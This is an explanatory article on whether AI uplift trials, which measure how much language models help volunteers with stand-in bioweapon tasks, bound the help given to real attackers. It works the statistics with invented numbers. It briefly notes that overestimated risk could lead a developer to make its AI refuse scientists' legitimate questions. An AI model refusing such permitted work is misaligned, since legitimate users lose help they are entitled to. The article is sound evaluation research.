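# Do AI uplift trials give a lower bound on how much AI helps real attackers?

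## What an uplift trial measures and what the lower-bound argument claims

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, give the model to only some of them, and compare how well the two groups do. In trials of misuse, the tasks stand in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. These trials test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers cite the results when they decide which safeguards a model needs.

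The volunteers are not attackers. According to a common argument, real attackers have more time and stronger motives, so they would gain at least as much from the model, and the measured gain is a lower bound on the attackers' gain. The argument is appealing partly because it seems to err on the side of caution. Whether it holds for a given trial depends on who took part, what they did, and what people without the model could have achieved by trying harder.

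### How a trial works

Uplift trials use a method from medicine. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill, patience and anything else that affects the outcome. The AI group has the model and normally the internet too. The comparison group does the same tasks, usually with only internet search. Graders score the work, and if the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

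OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early uplift trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of the experts and half of the students used only the internet, and the rest used the internet and the company's GPT-4. In supervised five-hour sessions, participants answered five written questions about stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

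Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran a longer and looser exercise at RAND, a US policy research organisation. Teams of three role-played as malicious groups and had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with each member working at most 80 hours. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

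Both trials involved only written work. Others have included laboratory work, including an eight-week trial with 153 novices in 2025. A novice here is a participant with little or no training in the task's field. Novices matter because a model might supply expertise they lack.

Researchers use stand-ins because they cannot recruit the people they worry about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that a researcher interested in terrorists has to guess which of the terrorists' characteristics matter and then look for those in volunteers. Security rules make the volunteers even less like attackers. OpenAI sensibly required every participant to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement, but this screens out the people whose behaviour the trial should help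 to predict.

### Uplift as a number

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than they would without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the model on the same attempt, so a trial compares a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. The difference between the two groups' results is the trial uplift.

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 30 people in the AI group and 20 in the comparison group finish the task. Assisted success, the probability of completing the task with the model, is 30 percent, and unaided success, the probability without it, is 20 percent. The trial uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio.

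The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when someone applies the result to other people. Suppose some attackers would succeed 2 percent of the time without the model. A gain of 10 percentage points would raise that to 12 percent, but a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 3 percent. Saying that attackers gain "at least as much" as participants is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

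Chance also affects the result, because another 200 volunteers would have produced slightly different numbers. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated trials. For the invented trial, the interval on the difference runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubled success rate. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about +4 to +16 points.

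The bottom of that interval, 4 points, is a lower limit that accounts for chance in which volunteers were drawn. The lower-bound argument is about a different limit, the least that AI helps real attackers. Attackers may differ from volunteers, and the interval would not account for that difference even if the trial were bigger.

Real trials of misuse tend to be small. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their trial could have detected a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times as large. OpenAI set a stricter standard for significance because it tested many outcomes. If it had tested only total accuracy, the gain would have counted as significant. Walsh (2024), in a commentary on both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the stricter standard. "No significant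 effect" in these reports means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, so there may still have been one.

### The lower-bound argument

Attacker uplift is the difference that an AI model makes to a real attacker, measured against what that attacker would have achieved without it. No trial observes it. The lower-bound argument tries to reach it from trial uplift:

1. Attackers have more time than trial participants.
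2. Attackers are more motivated than trial participants.
3. Attackers will learn to use the model better than trial participants did.
4. Therefore attackers gain at least as much from the model as participants did: attacker uplift is at least as large as trial uplift.

More time and motivation increase effort, meaning the hours, attempts, study and money that a person puts into the task. Learning to use the model improves elicitation, which means getting the most useful help the model can give. Better elicitation raises an attacker's chances only when the attacker has the model, but more effort can raise them either way, since a determined person who studies in a library for six months will also get further than a volunteer who spends an afternoon on the task. The conclusion is about the difference between success with the model and success without it, so the argument needs a premise, which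 it currently lacks, about what extra effort would achieve without the model.

### Where the argument appears

Researchers tend to state the argument one premise at a time, in remarks about a trial's limitations, and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. After reporting that language models gave no detectable help, Mouton and colleagues add that a group with "more time, advanced skills, additional resources, or elevated motivations" could conceivably use a model to plan or carry out an attack. They mention both time and motivation, but they claim only that such an attack is possible, not that the attackers would gain more than the RAND teams did.

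OpenAI comes closer on time. It lists the five-hour sessions as a limitation, commenting that malicious actors "are unlikely to be bound by such strict constraints." But the same paragraph reports that only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish in the time allowed. The median participant took a little over three hours. Most people stopped because they thought they were done, so a longer session might have changed little unless something also made them want to keep going. For this trial, at least, the lower-bound argument depends mostly on the premise about motivation.

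Some participants in the AI group never consulted GPT-4, and OpenAI concedes in the same report that its results "may understate the strength of LLMs" for that reason, but adds that hostile users might also wrongly dismiss the model. OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience with language models on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

People who run these trials have stated the learning premise most clearly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025 about uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. One, at an AI company, expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another complained that trials don't clearly separate how well people can use AI for a task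 now from how well they would perform if the developer released the model and users improved over the next few years. Trials usually measure current performance, but safety decisions usually require an estimate of future performance.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's own trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used Claude 4 models with safeguards removed scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials, and the attacker's persistence. The omission of persistence fits the lower-bound argument. The other two omissions count against it, because they are obstacles that participants don't face when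 writing a plan and that a chatbot may do little to remove. Anthropic concludes only that greater help to a non-expert attacker is plausible, which is about as much as the trial can support.

RAND's study also contains a little evidence on whether more capable users gain more. Besides the twelve main teams, the researchers gave models to three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all fifteen. The other team was expert in language models, and its plan scored highest, with 5.24 points against 3.57 for the internet-only team on the same scenario.

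The model may not explain the top team's score, although the score appears to fit what the argument predicts. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team scored well on biology mainly because it read the academic literature diligently, and it did not rely on the model for its central tactics. Its score may also be too high, because its plan did not go through a round of discussion among graders that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. No team with the same skills worked without a model, so there is no way to tell how much the model added. Walsh reasonably concludes that who is on the team probably matters more than whether the team has a chatbot.

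### Doubts about the inference

The 153-novice trial found signs that AI helped with individual steps but no significant effect on completing the three core tasks together. In February 2026, one of the people who ran the trial published their lessons from it on the website of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They wrote that "we don't yet know" whether randomised trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI on biology in the real world.

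The post gives reasons to suspect an underestimate. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and participants may be slow to learn. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of them never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the author says that more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps, and lists the underestimate as one of several hypotheses for why the trial and the written tests of models disagree. The post therefore supports the lower-bound argument only as a possibility.

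Paskov and colleagues write more generally that the students, professionals and subject experts who stand in for attackers in security studies have motivations, incentives and constraints that "differ systematically" from those of real adversaries. A larger sample does not reduce a systematic difference, and the direction of the difference is not obvious. For example, volunteers work openly, for pay, with equipment and support from the researchers, while attackers have to hide. According to earlier research quoted by Mouton and colleagues, limited means and the need to avoid detection severely hamper non-state groups that attempt a large biological attack. An attacker with years to prepare may still get fewer useful laboratory hours than a volunteer gets in eight weeks.

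McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who have run uplift studies and listed the problems that arise in them. The table sorts some of these problems by whether each would probably raise or lower the measured gain. The sorting is partly inference, because McCaslin and colleagues give a direction for only a few.

| Problem | Probable effect on trial uplift |
|---|---|
| Participants make too little use of the model, or lean on it and neglect the internet | Too low |
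| Members of the comparison group use AI secretly, or get tips from the AI group | Too low |
| Only the AI group receives training in AI, and the training gives away some of the science | Too high |
| Participants are more technically skilled than many attackers, as staff of an AI company would be | Too high if skill with the model matters most, too low if skilled people need less help |
| Pay does not produce the drive of a persistent attacker | Unclear, since a stronger incentive could lift both groups |
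| The trial lasts days and an attacker could learn for months | Unclear, for the same reason |

The rows on motivation and time matter most to the lower-bound argument, but neither has a clear direction. McCaslin and colleagues say that incentives can have a "dramatic effect" on performance and that learning over days may look very different from learning over months. Both statements are about how well people perform, not about the gap between people with the model and people without it.

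Expectations can distort that gap too. Participants know whether they have the model, and Paskov and colleagues note that the results may partly reflect what participants believe AI can do. Participants who expect help may persist longer, and those in the comparison group may give up early if they feel disadvantaged, which a determined attacker without a chatbot would not do.

### What turns on the answer

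GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from an AI governance research institute, presents a model for estimating risk from figures on how much AI helps people. Its worked example assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to produce a pathogen of a given complexity by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. Suppose the 10 points came from a trial. If they are a minimum for attackers, the risk estimate is, if anything, too low, other inputs being equal, and a developer has a strong reason to act on it. Otherwise, the estimate could be too high, and a developer who acts on it could make its AI refuse scientists' legitimate questions.

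The lower-bound question now matters in practice because positive results are no longer rare. Anthropic's planning trials found uplift, and Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that non-experts with AI consistently outperformed a group with only internet access on computer-based biology tasks.

If the lower-bound argument is right, a trial that finds no gain shows only that attackers gain zero or more, which almost everyone already believed. Reassurance requires an upper bound, and under this argument trials do not provide one. Anyone who accepts the argument can therefore treat trial results as grounds for alarm but never for reassurance. Mouton and colleagues come near this position when they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." They add that participants with too little expertise, or an unrealistic design, could have produced a null result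 however capable the models were. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed makes the narrower point that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on the routes that the trial left out.

The METR post still treats its null result as informative. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. Lowering them is reasonable, but it assumes that trial uplift is evidence about attacker uplift in both directions, whereas a lower bound would show only that attacker uplift is at least as large as trial uplift. To be consistent, people who do this must make the same assumption when the next trial comes out positive.

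Trial results have to stay useful for a long time because trials are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. The METR post therefore proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release, and it advises companies to build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 without proof of a minimum gain, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. A company that follows that rule can act without the lower-bound argument, but one that waits for measured uplift to pass a threshold has to decide whether that measurement is a minimum for attackers, a maximum, or neither.

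## Why a lower bound on assisted success is not a lower bound on uplift

Uplift is success with the model minus success without it. An attacker's extra time and motivation raise both. If they raise unassisted success by more than assisted success, attackers gain less from the model than trial participants did.

Suppose that trial participants complete the task 10 percent of the time without the model and 30 percent of the time with it. A determined attacker with a year to work on the task would complete it 60 percent of the time without the model and 70 percent with it. The attacker does better than the participants in both conditions, but the attacker's uplift is only 10 percentage points, while the trial's is 20. Trial uplift is therefore not a lower bound on this attacker's uplift, even though all the premises of the argument can be true of the attacker.

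An attacker who succeeds 85 percent of the time without AI can gain at most 15 percentage points from it, however well they use the model. If a trial measures a larger gain, that gain can't be a lower bound on this attacker's uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists ceiling effects like this among the things that can mislead researchers. It also warns that the effect of AI can differ between kinds of people, giving the example of a model that helps novices a great deal and experts not at all. Results from a sample of mostly novices would then overstate what experts gain.

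### Attacker uplift in symbols

Let s(e, a) be the probability that a person who puts in effort e completes the task, where a is 1 if the person has the model and 0 if not. Using one function s for everybody treats participants and attackers as differing only in effort, which is the difference that matters most to the lower-bound argument. If participants in both groups put in effort f, trial uplift is

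s(f, 1) − s(f, 0).

An attacker may work more or less depending on whether the model is available. Let e₁ be the attacker's effort with the model and e₀ the effort without it. Attacker uplift is then

s(e₁, 1) − s(e₀, 0).

It helps to consider a third case, in which the attacker has the model but works exactly as hard as they would have without it. The probability of success in that case is s(e₀, 1). Adding and subtracting it splits attacker uplift into two parts:

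[s(e₀, 1) − s(e₀, 0)] + [s(e₁, 1) − s(e₀, 1)].

The first bracket is the uplift if the attacker works as hard with the model as without it. The second is the change in success from adjusting effort once the model is available. The attacker in the example might have succeeded 75 percent of the time with the model at the same effort, but worked less and succeeded 70 percent of the time. The first bracket is then 15 points and the second is −5, which add up to the attacker's total uplift of 10 points.

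Attacker uplift is at least as large as trial uplift exactly when

[s(e₀, 1) − s(e₀, 0)] − [s(f, 1) − s(f, 0)] ≥ s(e₀, 1) − s(e₁, 1).

The left side is how much more the model helps at the attacker's unaided effort than at the participants' effort. The right side is how much the attacker's chance of success drops from working less hard with the model than without it. The extra help at higher effort has to make up for any such drop. If the attacker works equally hard with the model, the right side is zero. If the attacker works harder with it, and harder work raises the chance of success, the right side is negative and the condition is easier to meet.

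AI is a complement to effort if it helps people more when they put in more effort. A model whose advice helps only people patient enough to test and correct it would be a complement. If the model is a complement at every level of effort between f and e₀, and the attacker's unaided effort is at least as great as the participants', then the left side of the condition cannot be negative, so the first part of attacker uplift is at least as large as trial uplift. AI is a substitute for effort if it helps people less when they put in more effort, for instance because it finds in a minute what a determined person would have found in a week of reading. The first part is then smaller than trial uplift for anyone who works harder than the participants.

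Complementarity does not settle the second part, because it describes how effort and AI combine to produce success, not how long an attacker decides to work. An attacker who keeps working as long as another hour is worth the effort has a reason to work longer with a complementary model, since each hour adds more. But an attacker who works only until the result looks good enough may stop much sooner with a model that produces an answer that looks finished. This behavior is plausible, since most people in OpenAI's trial stopped because they thought they were done.

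Suppose that a different attacker would succeed 30 percent of the time unaided and 55 percent of the time with the model at the same effort. The first part is then 25 points, which is more than the trial uplift of 20, as expected under complementarity. If the attacker puts in less effort with the model and succeeds only 45 percent of the time, the second part is −10 points and attacker uplift is 15. An attacker might also work harder with the model than they would have alone, if using it convinces them that the project is feasible. Attacker uplift could then exceed trial uplift even if AI is a substitute for effort.

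### A bound that needs one assumption

Using this condition requires knowing how effort and AI combine, which most trials don't measure. A weaker bound avoids this problem by assuming only that attackers with the model succeed at least as often as participants with the model did. The premises of the lower-bound argument support this assumption, although it can fail if attackers are less skilled or worse equipped than the participants.

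Subtracting the attacker's unaided success from both sides of the assumption gives the bound:

attacker uplift ≥ the trial's assisted success − the attacker's unaided success.

The comparison group's result does not appear in this formula because it measures what participants could do without the model, while the bound depends on what attackers could do without it. The formula also does not include the function s, so the bound holds however much effort the attacker decides to make and whether AI is a complement or a substitute.

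In the invented trial, assisted success was 30 percent. For an attacker who would succeed 25 percent of the time unaided, the lower bound on uplift is therefore only 5 points. For one who would succeed 60 percent of the time, it is −30 points, which is true but useless. The bound equals the trial uplift of 20 points when the attacker's unaided success rate is 10 percent, as in the comparison group. In general, the bound equals the trial uplift minus the amount by which the attacker's unaided success rate exceeds the comparison group's. People who make the lower-bound argument in effect assume that this amount is zero, while also claiming that attackers are more capable than trial participants.

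The argument is right about an attacker who would almost certainly fail unaided. If unaided success is 2 percent, attacker uplift is at least 28 points, which is more than the trial measured. If it is zero, the entire assisted success rate of 30 percent counts as uplift. People who find the argument obvious may well have in mind an attacker without scientific training who would fail however long they searched the internet. Extra time and motivation do little for that person without the model, so their unaided success rate stays near zero.

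Uplift on the trial's task depends on the attacker's unaided chance of completing that task, which may be much higher than the chance of carrying out a whole attack. A small group might have almost no chance of causing mass casualties by itself but still be able to write a passable plan after six months in a library. If the trial's task is to write the plan, the group is likely to succeed without the model, so the model may add little to its chance of success even if trial participants who use the model score high.

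A population of attackers can also contain both kinds of people. Suppose nine in ten would succeed 2 percent of the time unaided and one in ten would succeed 80 percent of the time. Their average unaided success rate is 9.8 percent. If attackers with the model succeed on average at least as often as participants did, which was 30 percent of the time, average uplift is at least 20.2 points. Nearly all of that guaranteed gain goes to the nine in ten who rarely succeed unaided, and the others, who were the most dangerous before the model existed, may gain nothing.

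### What monotonicity assumptions add

The one-assumption bound comes from partial identification, a branch of econometrics that finds the range of answers consistent with the data when the data don't determine a single answer. The economist Charles Manski published an early result of this kind in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates it for a treatment that people either get or don't and an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Researchers see each person's outcome with the treatment or without it, never both. Manski set the unseen outcomes first to one extreme and then to the other. Since each person has one unseen outcome, the resulting range for the average effect is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. An uplift trial shows neither outcome for real attackers, so their range is wider, from −100 to +100 points.

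Assumptions can narrow such a range. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, introduced one that closely resembles the premises about attackers. They studied how much an extra year of school raises wages, and assumed that people with higher scores on an aptitude test, the AFQT, would earn at least as much, on average, as people with lower scores at any given level of schooling. A trait with this property is a monotone instrumental variable. The assumption leaves open whether an extra year of school raises wages by more for high scorers than for low scorers.

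Being an attacker could be treated like having a high test score, by assuming that attackers succeed at least as often as participants both with the model and without it. The table applies this and other assumptions to the invented trial, in which 10 percent of participants succeeded without the model and 30 percent succeeded with it.

| What one assumes about attackers | Possible attacker uplift, in percentage points |
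|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 to +100 |
| With the model, they do at least as well as participants with it | −70 to +100 |
| The same, and without the model they do at least as well as participants without it | −70 to +90 |
| Both of these, and the model never lowers an attacker's chance of success | 0 to +90 |
| With the model, they do at least as well as participants with it, and their unaided success is 60 percent | −30 to +40 |
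| With the model, they do at least as well as participants with it, and their unaided success is 2 percent | +28 to +98 |

Assuming that attackers also do better than trial participants without the model lowers the top of the range, because people who already succeed more often have less room to improve. It doesn't raise the bottom, which is above zero only in the row that puts unaided success at 2 percent. Adding the assumption that the model never lowers anyone's chance of success (economists call this monotone treatment response) raises a negative bottom to zero but no higher, and even this assumption could be wrong for a model that confidently misleads its users.

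Similarly, when Manski and Pepper studied wages, the test-score assumption had "little identifying power" alone, but gave fairly tight bounds when they combined it with two others: that more schooling never lowers a person's wage, and that people who chose more schooling would earn at least as much as others at any given level of schooling. This was possible because their data contained the wages of the people they wanted to learn about. Uplift researchers have no results from attackers to combine with further assumptions.

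The claim that effort raises success is also ambiguous. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, point out that "response is monotone in v" can mean that people with more of v do better on average than people with less, or that any given person would do better with more of v. The second meaning is plausible for effort, since most people would get further with another hundred hours. But it doesn't imply that attackers, who put in more hours, do better than volunteers, who may have better training or a proper laboratory. Under either meaning, the claim is about how often people succeed, not how much the model adds.

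Economists also make assumptions about the shape of the curve. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, examined what follows if outcomes only rise with treatment, and if they also rise by less and less. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, added diminishing returns to assumptions that Manski and Pepper had used, and obtained substantially smaller upper bounds on the returns to schooling. An upper bound on uplift would be useful to someone seeking reassurance about AI. To get a lower bound without knowing attackers' unaided success, a researcher would have to assume something about the gap between assisted and unaided success, such as complementarity.

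### Differences, ratios and odds

Odds, which researchers often use, are another scale besides differences and ratios for comparing attackers with participants. They are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50 percent chance is odds of 1 and a 90 percent chance is odds of 9. The odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. The table shows what happens when a model doubles the odds for three people who have different chances of success without it.

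| Unaided success | Assisted success | Difference, in points | Ratio of success rates | Proportional fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.90 | 5% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 | 47% |

The odds ratio is 2 in every row, so on that scale the model helps all three people equally. The gain in percentage points is largest when unaided success is about 41 percent. As unaided success rises, the ratio of assisted to unaided success shrinks, while the proportional fall in failures grows. If participants start at 5 percent and attackers at 50 percent, attackers gain more percentage points but have a smaller ratio of success rates. If participants start at 50 percent and attackers at 90 percent, attackers gain less on both of those measures, but their failures fall by a larger proportion.

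Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that cuts the risk of stroke by 40% in patients at mild and moderate risk alike. The treatment lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the mild group and 8 percentage points in the moderate group, so doctors have to treat 167 patients in the mild group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the moderate group.

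The same paper uses Russian roulette to show how an effect can shrink without the cause changing. The game gives each player a one-in-six chance of dying, but it cannot add to the deaths of people who would have died of other causes during the study. If a fraction b would have died anyway, the game raises the death rate by (1 − b)/6, which approaches zero as b approaches 1. The ratio of survival rates with and without the game is 5/6 for any b below 1. Colnet and colleagues conclude that when a treatment only makes an event more likely, comparing the shares of people who escape the event gives the measure that depends least on baseline risk.

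Success at a task could work in the same way if the model gives everyone one more chance to succeed. In the original example, 90 percent of participants failed without the model and 70 percent failed with it, so the model removed 22 percent of failures. The attacker's failure rate fell from 40 to 30 percent, a reduction of 25 percent. By this measure the attacker gains slightly more than the participants, so the lower bound holds. But most safety decisions depend on how many additional attacks would succeed. The difference in percentage points measures that directly, and it is half as large for the attacker as for the participants.

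Published trials measure uplift on different scales. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Some report differences in mean scores, while others report ratios, such as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in one controlled trial, and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices in another. A ratio of 4.16 cannot be a minimum for everyone, because a person who already scores above about 24 percent without AI would have to score over 100 percent with it.

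Odds ratios never produce impossible percentages, but the odds ratio for a whole population need not be an average of the odds ratios of the groups within it. In a made-up example from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and the same among men, but 0.26 for everyone together. A trial that mixed novices and experts could therefore report an odds ratio that applied to neither group.

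### Carrying a trial's result to other people

Statisticians can apply a trial's findings to people who were not in it by measuring the effect separately for each kind of participant and then reweighting the results to match the target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) calls this "transportability" only when some of that population could not have joined the trial. Attackers are an extreme case, since OpenAI, for one, ran criminal background checks on its volunteers. If an uplift trial found a gain of 25 points among people who put in little effort and 5 points among people who put in a lot, and four in five attackers put in a lot, the estimate for attackers would be 9 points.

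Colnet and colleagues show that when uplift is measured as a difference in points, researchers need to adjust only for traits that change the size of the effect. Ratios generally require adjusting for everything that predicts success. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user in ways that nobody fully understands yet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls it "probably impossible" to draw a truly representative sample for this kind of study, and recommends recording as much about each participant as ethical review allows, which makes some reweighting possible later.

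Reweighting also requires the trial to include participants comparable to every kind of attacker. No participant in an eight-week study has spent two years on the task, so reweighting can't account for attackers who have. Researchers can restrict the conclusion to attackers who resemble the participants, but the lower-bound argument is about attackers who go further than the participants did.

Taking part in a trial can change how people perform, for example through regular contact with the research team. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, prove that a trial's result can still carry over if the usual conditions hold, including the one about counterparts, and if the treatment adds as much outside the trial as inside it among people with the same measured traits. The lower-bound argument needs only a weaker version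 of this last condition, that the model adds *at least* as much outside the trial. That is still an assumption about the gap between assisted and unassisted success, and greater effort by attackers does not establish it.

Ung and colleagues mention one way to gather evidence on such an assumption. A heart-disease trial randomly assigned more than 12,000 participants to a statin or a placebo, and separately to blood-pressure drugs or a placebo. This let the researchers check whether the statin's relative effect differed in people who also took the blood-pressure drugs, and they found no strong evidence that it did. An uplift trial could randomise effort in the same way, by offering some participants in each group much higher pay or more time. If the gap between the AI group and the comparison group widened with effort, that would support complementarity, at least over the range tested. However,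 in a trial with four equal groups, estimating the change in the gap as precisely as the gap itself takes about four times as many people.

A result on the relative scale can carry over too, but Ung and colleagues show that an effect is unlikely to stay constant on both the relative and absolute scales. Participants who go from 10 to 30 percent gain 20 points and triple their success rate. An attacker who starts at 60 percent could gain 20 points but could not triple their success rate. Carrying over a ratio, unlike a difference, also requires data on the target population's outcomes without the treatment, which for an uplift trial would be attackers' unaided success rates.

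## When AI replaces effort that attackers would supply anyway

The lower-bound argument fails mainly when AI replaces work that attackers would have done themselves and the trial ends before the comparison group has time to do that work.

Two calculations with invented numbers show when this happens. In one, AI only makes people faster, and in the other, it lets some people finish who otherwise never would.

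### If AI only makes people faster

Suppose that everyone would complete the task eventually, after an average of 400 hours of work without AI or 200 hours with it. Suppose also that the chance of finishing in the next hour stays the same however long a person has been trying. The probability of finishing within T hours is then

1 − exp(−T/400) without AI, and

1 − exp(−T/200) with AI.

Here exp(−T/400) is the fraction of people without AI who still haven't finished after T hours. In a trial that lasts 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, 32.3 percent of the comparison group and 54.2 percent of the AI group finish. The trial uplift is 21.9 percentage points.

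Now take attackers who work longer than the participants, and who work the same number of hours whether or not they have AI. If u is their unaided success rate, their failure rate is 1 − u. Doubling their speed squares the failure rate, so attacker uplift is

(1 − u) − (1 − u)² = u(1 − u).

The uplift is largest, at 25 points, when u is one half, which happens at about 277 hours. After that it falls, because most attackers would have finished without help. It is back to 21.9 points at about 452 hours and below 1 point at 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The lower bound therefore holds for attackers who work between 156 and about 452 hours and fails for those who work longer. AI is a complement to effort for the first 277 hours and a substitute afterwards, even though it doubles people's speed throughout.

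The one-assumption bound from the previous section is more conservative here. It equals assisted success in the trial minus the attacker's unaided success, and it reaches zero at 312 hours, when an attacker without AI does as well as a participant with AI did in 156 hours.

These limits depend heavily on how hard the task is. If it took 4,000 hours on average without AI and 2,000 with it, a 156-hour trial would show an uplift of only 3.7 percentage points. An attacker's uplift would fall below that only after about 13,000 hours of work, more than six years full-time. A pure speed-up is therefore a problem for the lower-bound argument mainly when persistent attackers would probably succeed at the trial's task without AI. Researchers have some reason to choose such tasks, because it is hard to detect a difference between groups when almost nobody finishes.

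Motivating volunteers better doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests paying participants so that their motivation resembles a malicious actor's. If higher pay led both groups in the 156-hour trial to work for 600 hours, more people in each group would finish, but the trial uplift would fall from 21.9 to 17.3 points.

### If AI enables more people to finish

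Suppose instead that only 10 percent of people could ever complete the task without AI, however long they tried, and that AI raises this share to 30 percent. Those who can finish take 400 hours on average in either case, so AI doesn't make anyone faster. The difference between assisted and unaided success after T hours is

0.20 × (1 − exp(−T/400)).

At 156 hours, 9.7 percent of the AI group and 3.2 percent of the comparison group have finished, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap grows to 19.9 points at 2,000 hours and never shrinks, so the lower bound holds for every attacker who works at least as long as the participants. Extra hours help people with AI more because more of them can use the time to finish.

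The table compares the two invented cases. In the "faster" case, AI only doubles people's speed. In the "more able" case, it only raises the share of people who can ever finish.

| Hours of work | Unaided success, faster | Assisted success, faster | Uplift in points, faster | Uplift in points, more able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8% | 22.1% | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 156 | 32.3% | 54.2% | 21.9 | 6.5 |
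| 277 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 452 | 67.7% | 89.6% | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 99.3% | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 | 19.9 |

A real system would probably both speed people up and raise the share who can ever finish. If AI doubled everyone's speed and raised that share from 10 to 30 percent, the trial uplift at 156 hours would be 13.0 points. Uplift for attackers who kept working would rise to almost 21 points, then settle at 20, so the trial would still give a lower bound. But if AI doubled everyone's speed and raised the share only from 80 to 90 percent, the trial uplift would be 22.9 points, while very persistent attackers would gain about 10. Trial uplift is a lower bound for very persistent attackers only if it is no larger than the increase in the share of people who can ever finish. Most trials are too short to measure that increase directly.

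### When people change how hard they work

Both calculations assume that people work the same number of hours with AI as without it. But people adjust their effort to what they expect to gain from it, and economists have studied how this affects experiments.

*Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) examines experiments whose outcome depends heavily on effort that researchers can't observe. It argues that a standard randomised trial remains internally consistent, but that hidden effort makes its result less reliable for other people and settings. It proposes trials that also reveal how participants value the treatment. Researchers ask participants how much they would pay for the treatment and take the answers into account when assigning it, as Berk Özler explains in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. In a blind version, researchers also vary the chance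 of receiving the treatment and tell participants their chance. A person who expects the treatment will work accordingly even without it, so comparing people with different expectations helps separate the effect of effort from that of the treatment. Uplift trials can't easily use the blind version, because participants can tell whether they have a chatbot.

A farming experiment shows how large the effect of expectations might be. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, randomly divided 583 households in Tanzania into four groups and gave each household either modern or traditional cowpea seed. Two groups knew which type they had, but the other two groups and the staff who dealt with them did not. To make the varieties look alike, the researchers dusted the traditional seed with the same purple powder as the modern seed.

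| | Modern seed | Traditional seed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew the variety | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg |
| Farmers did not know the variety | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg |

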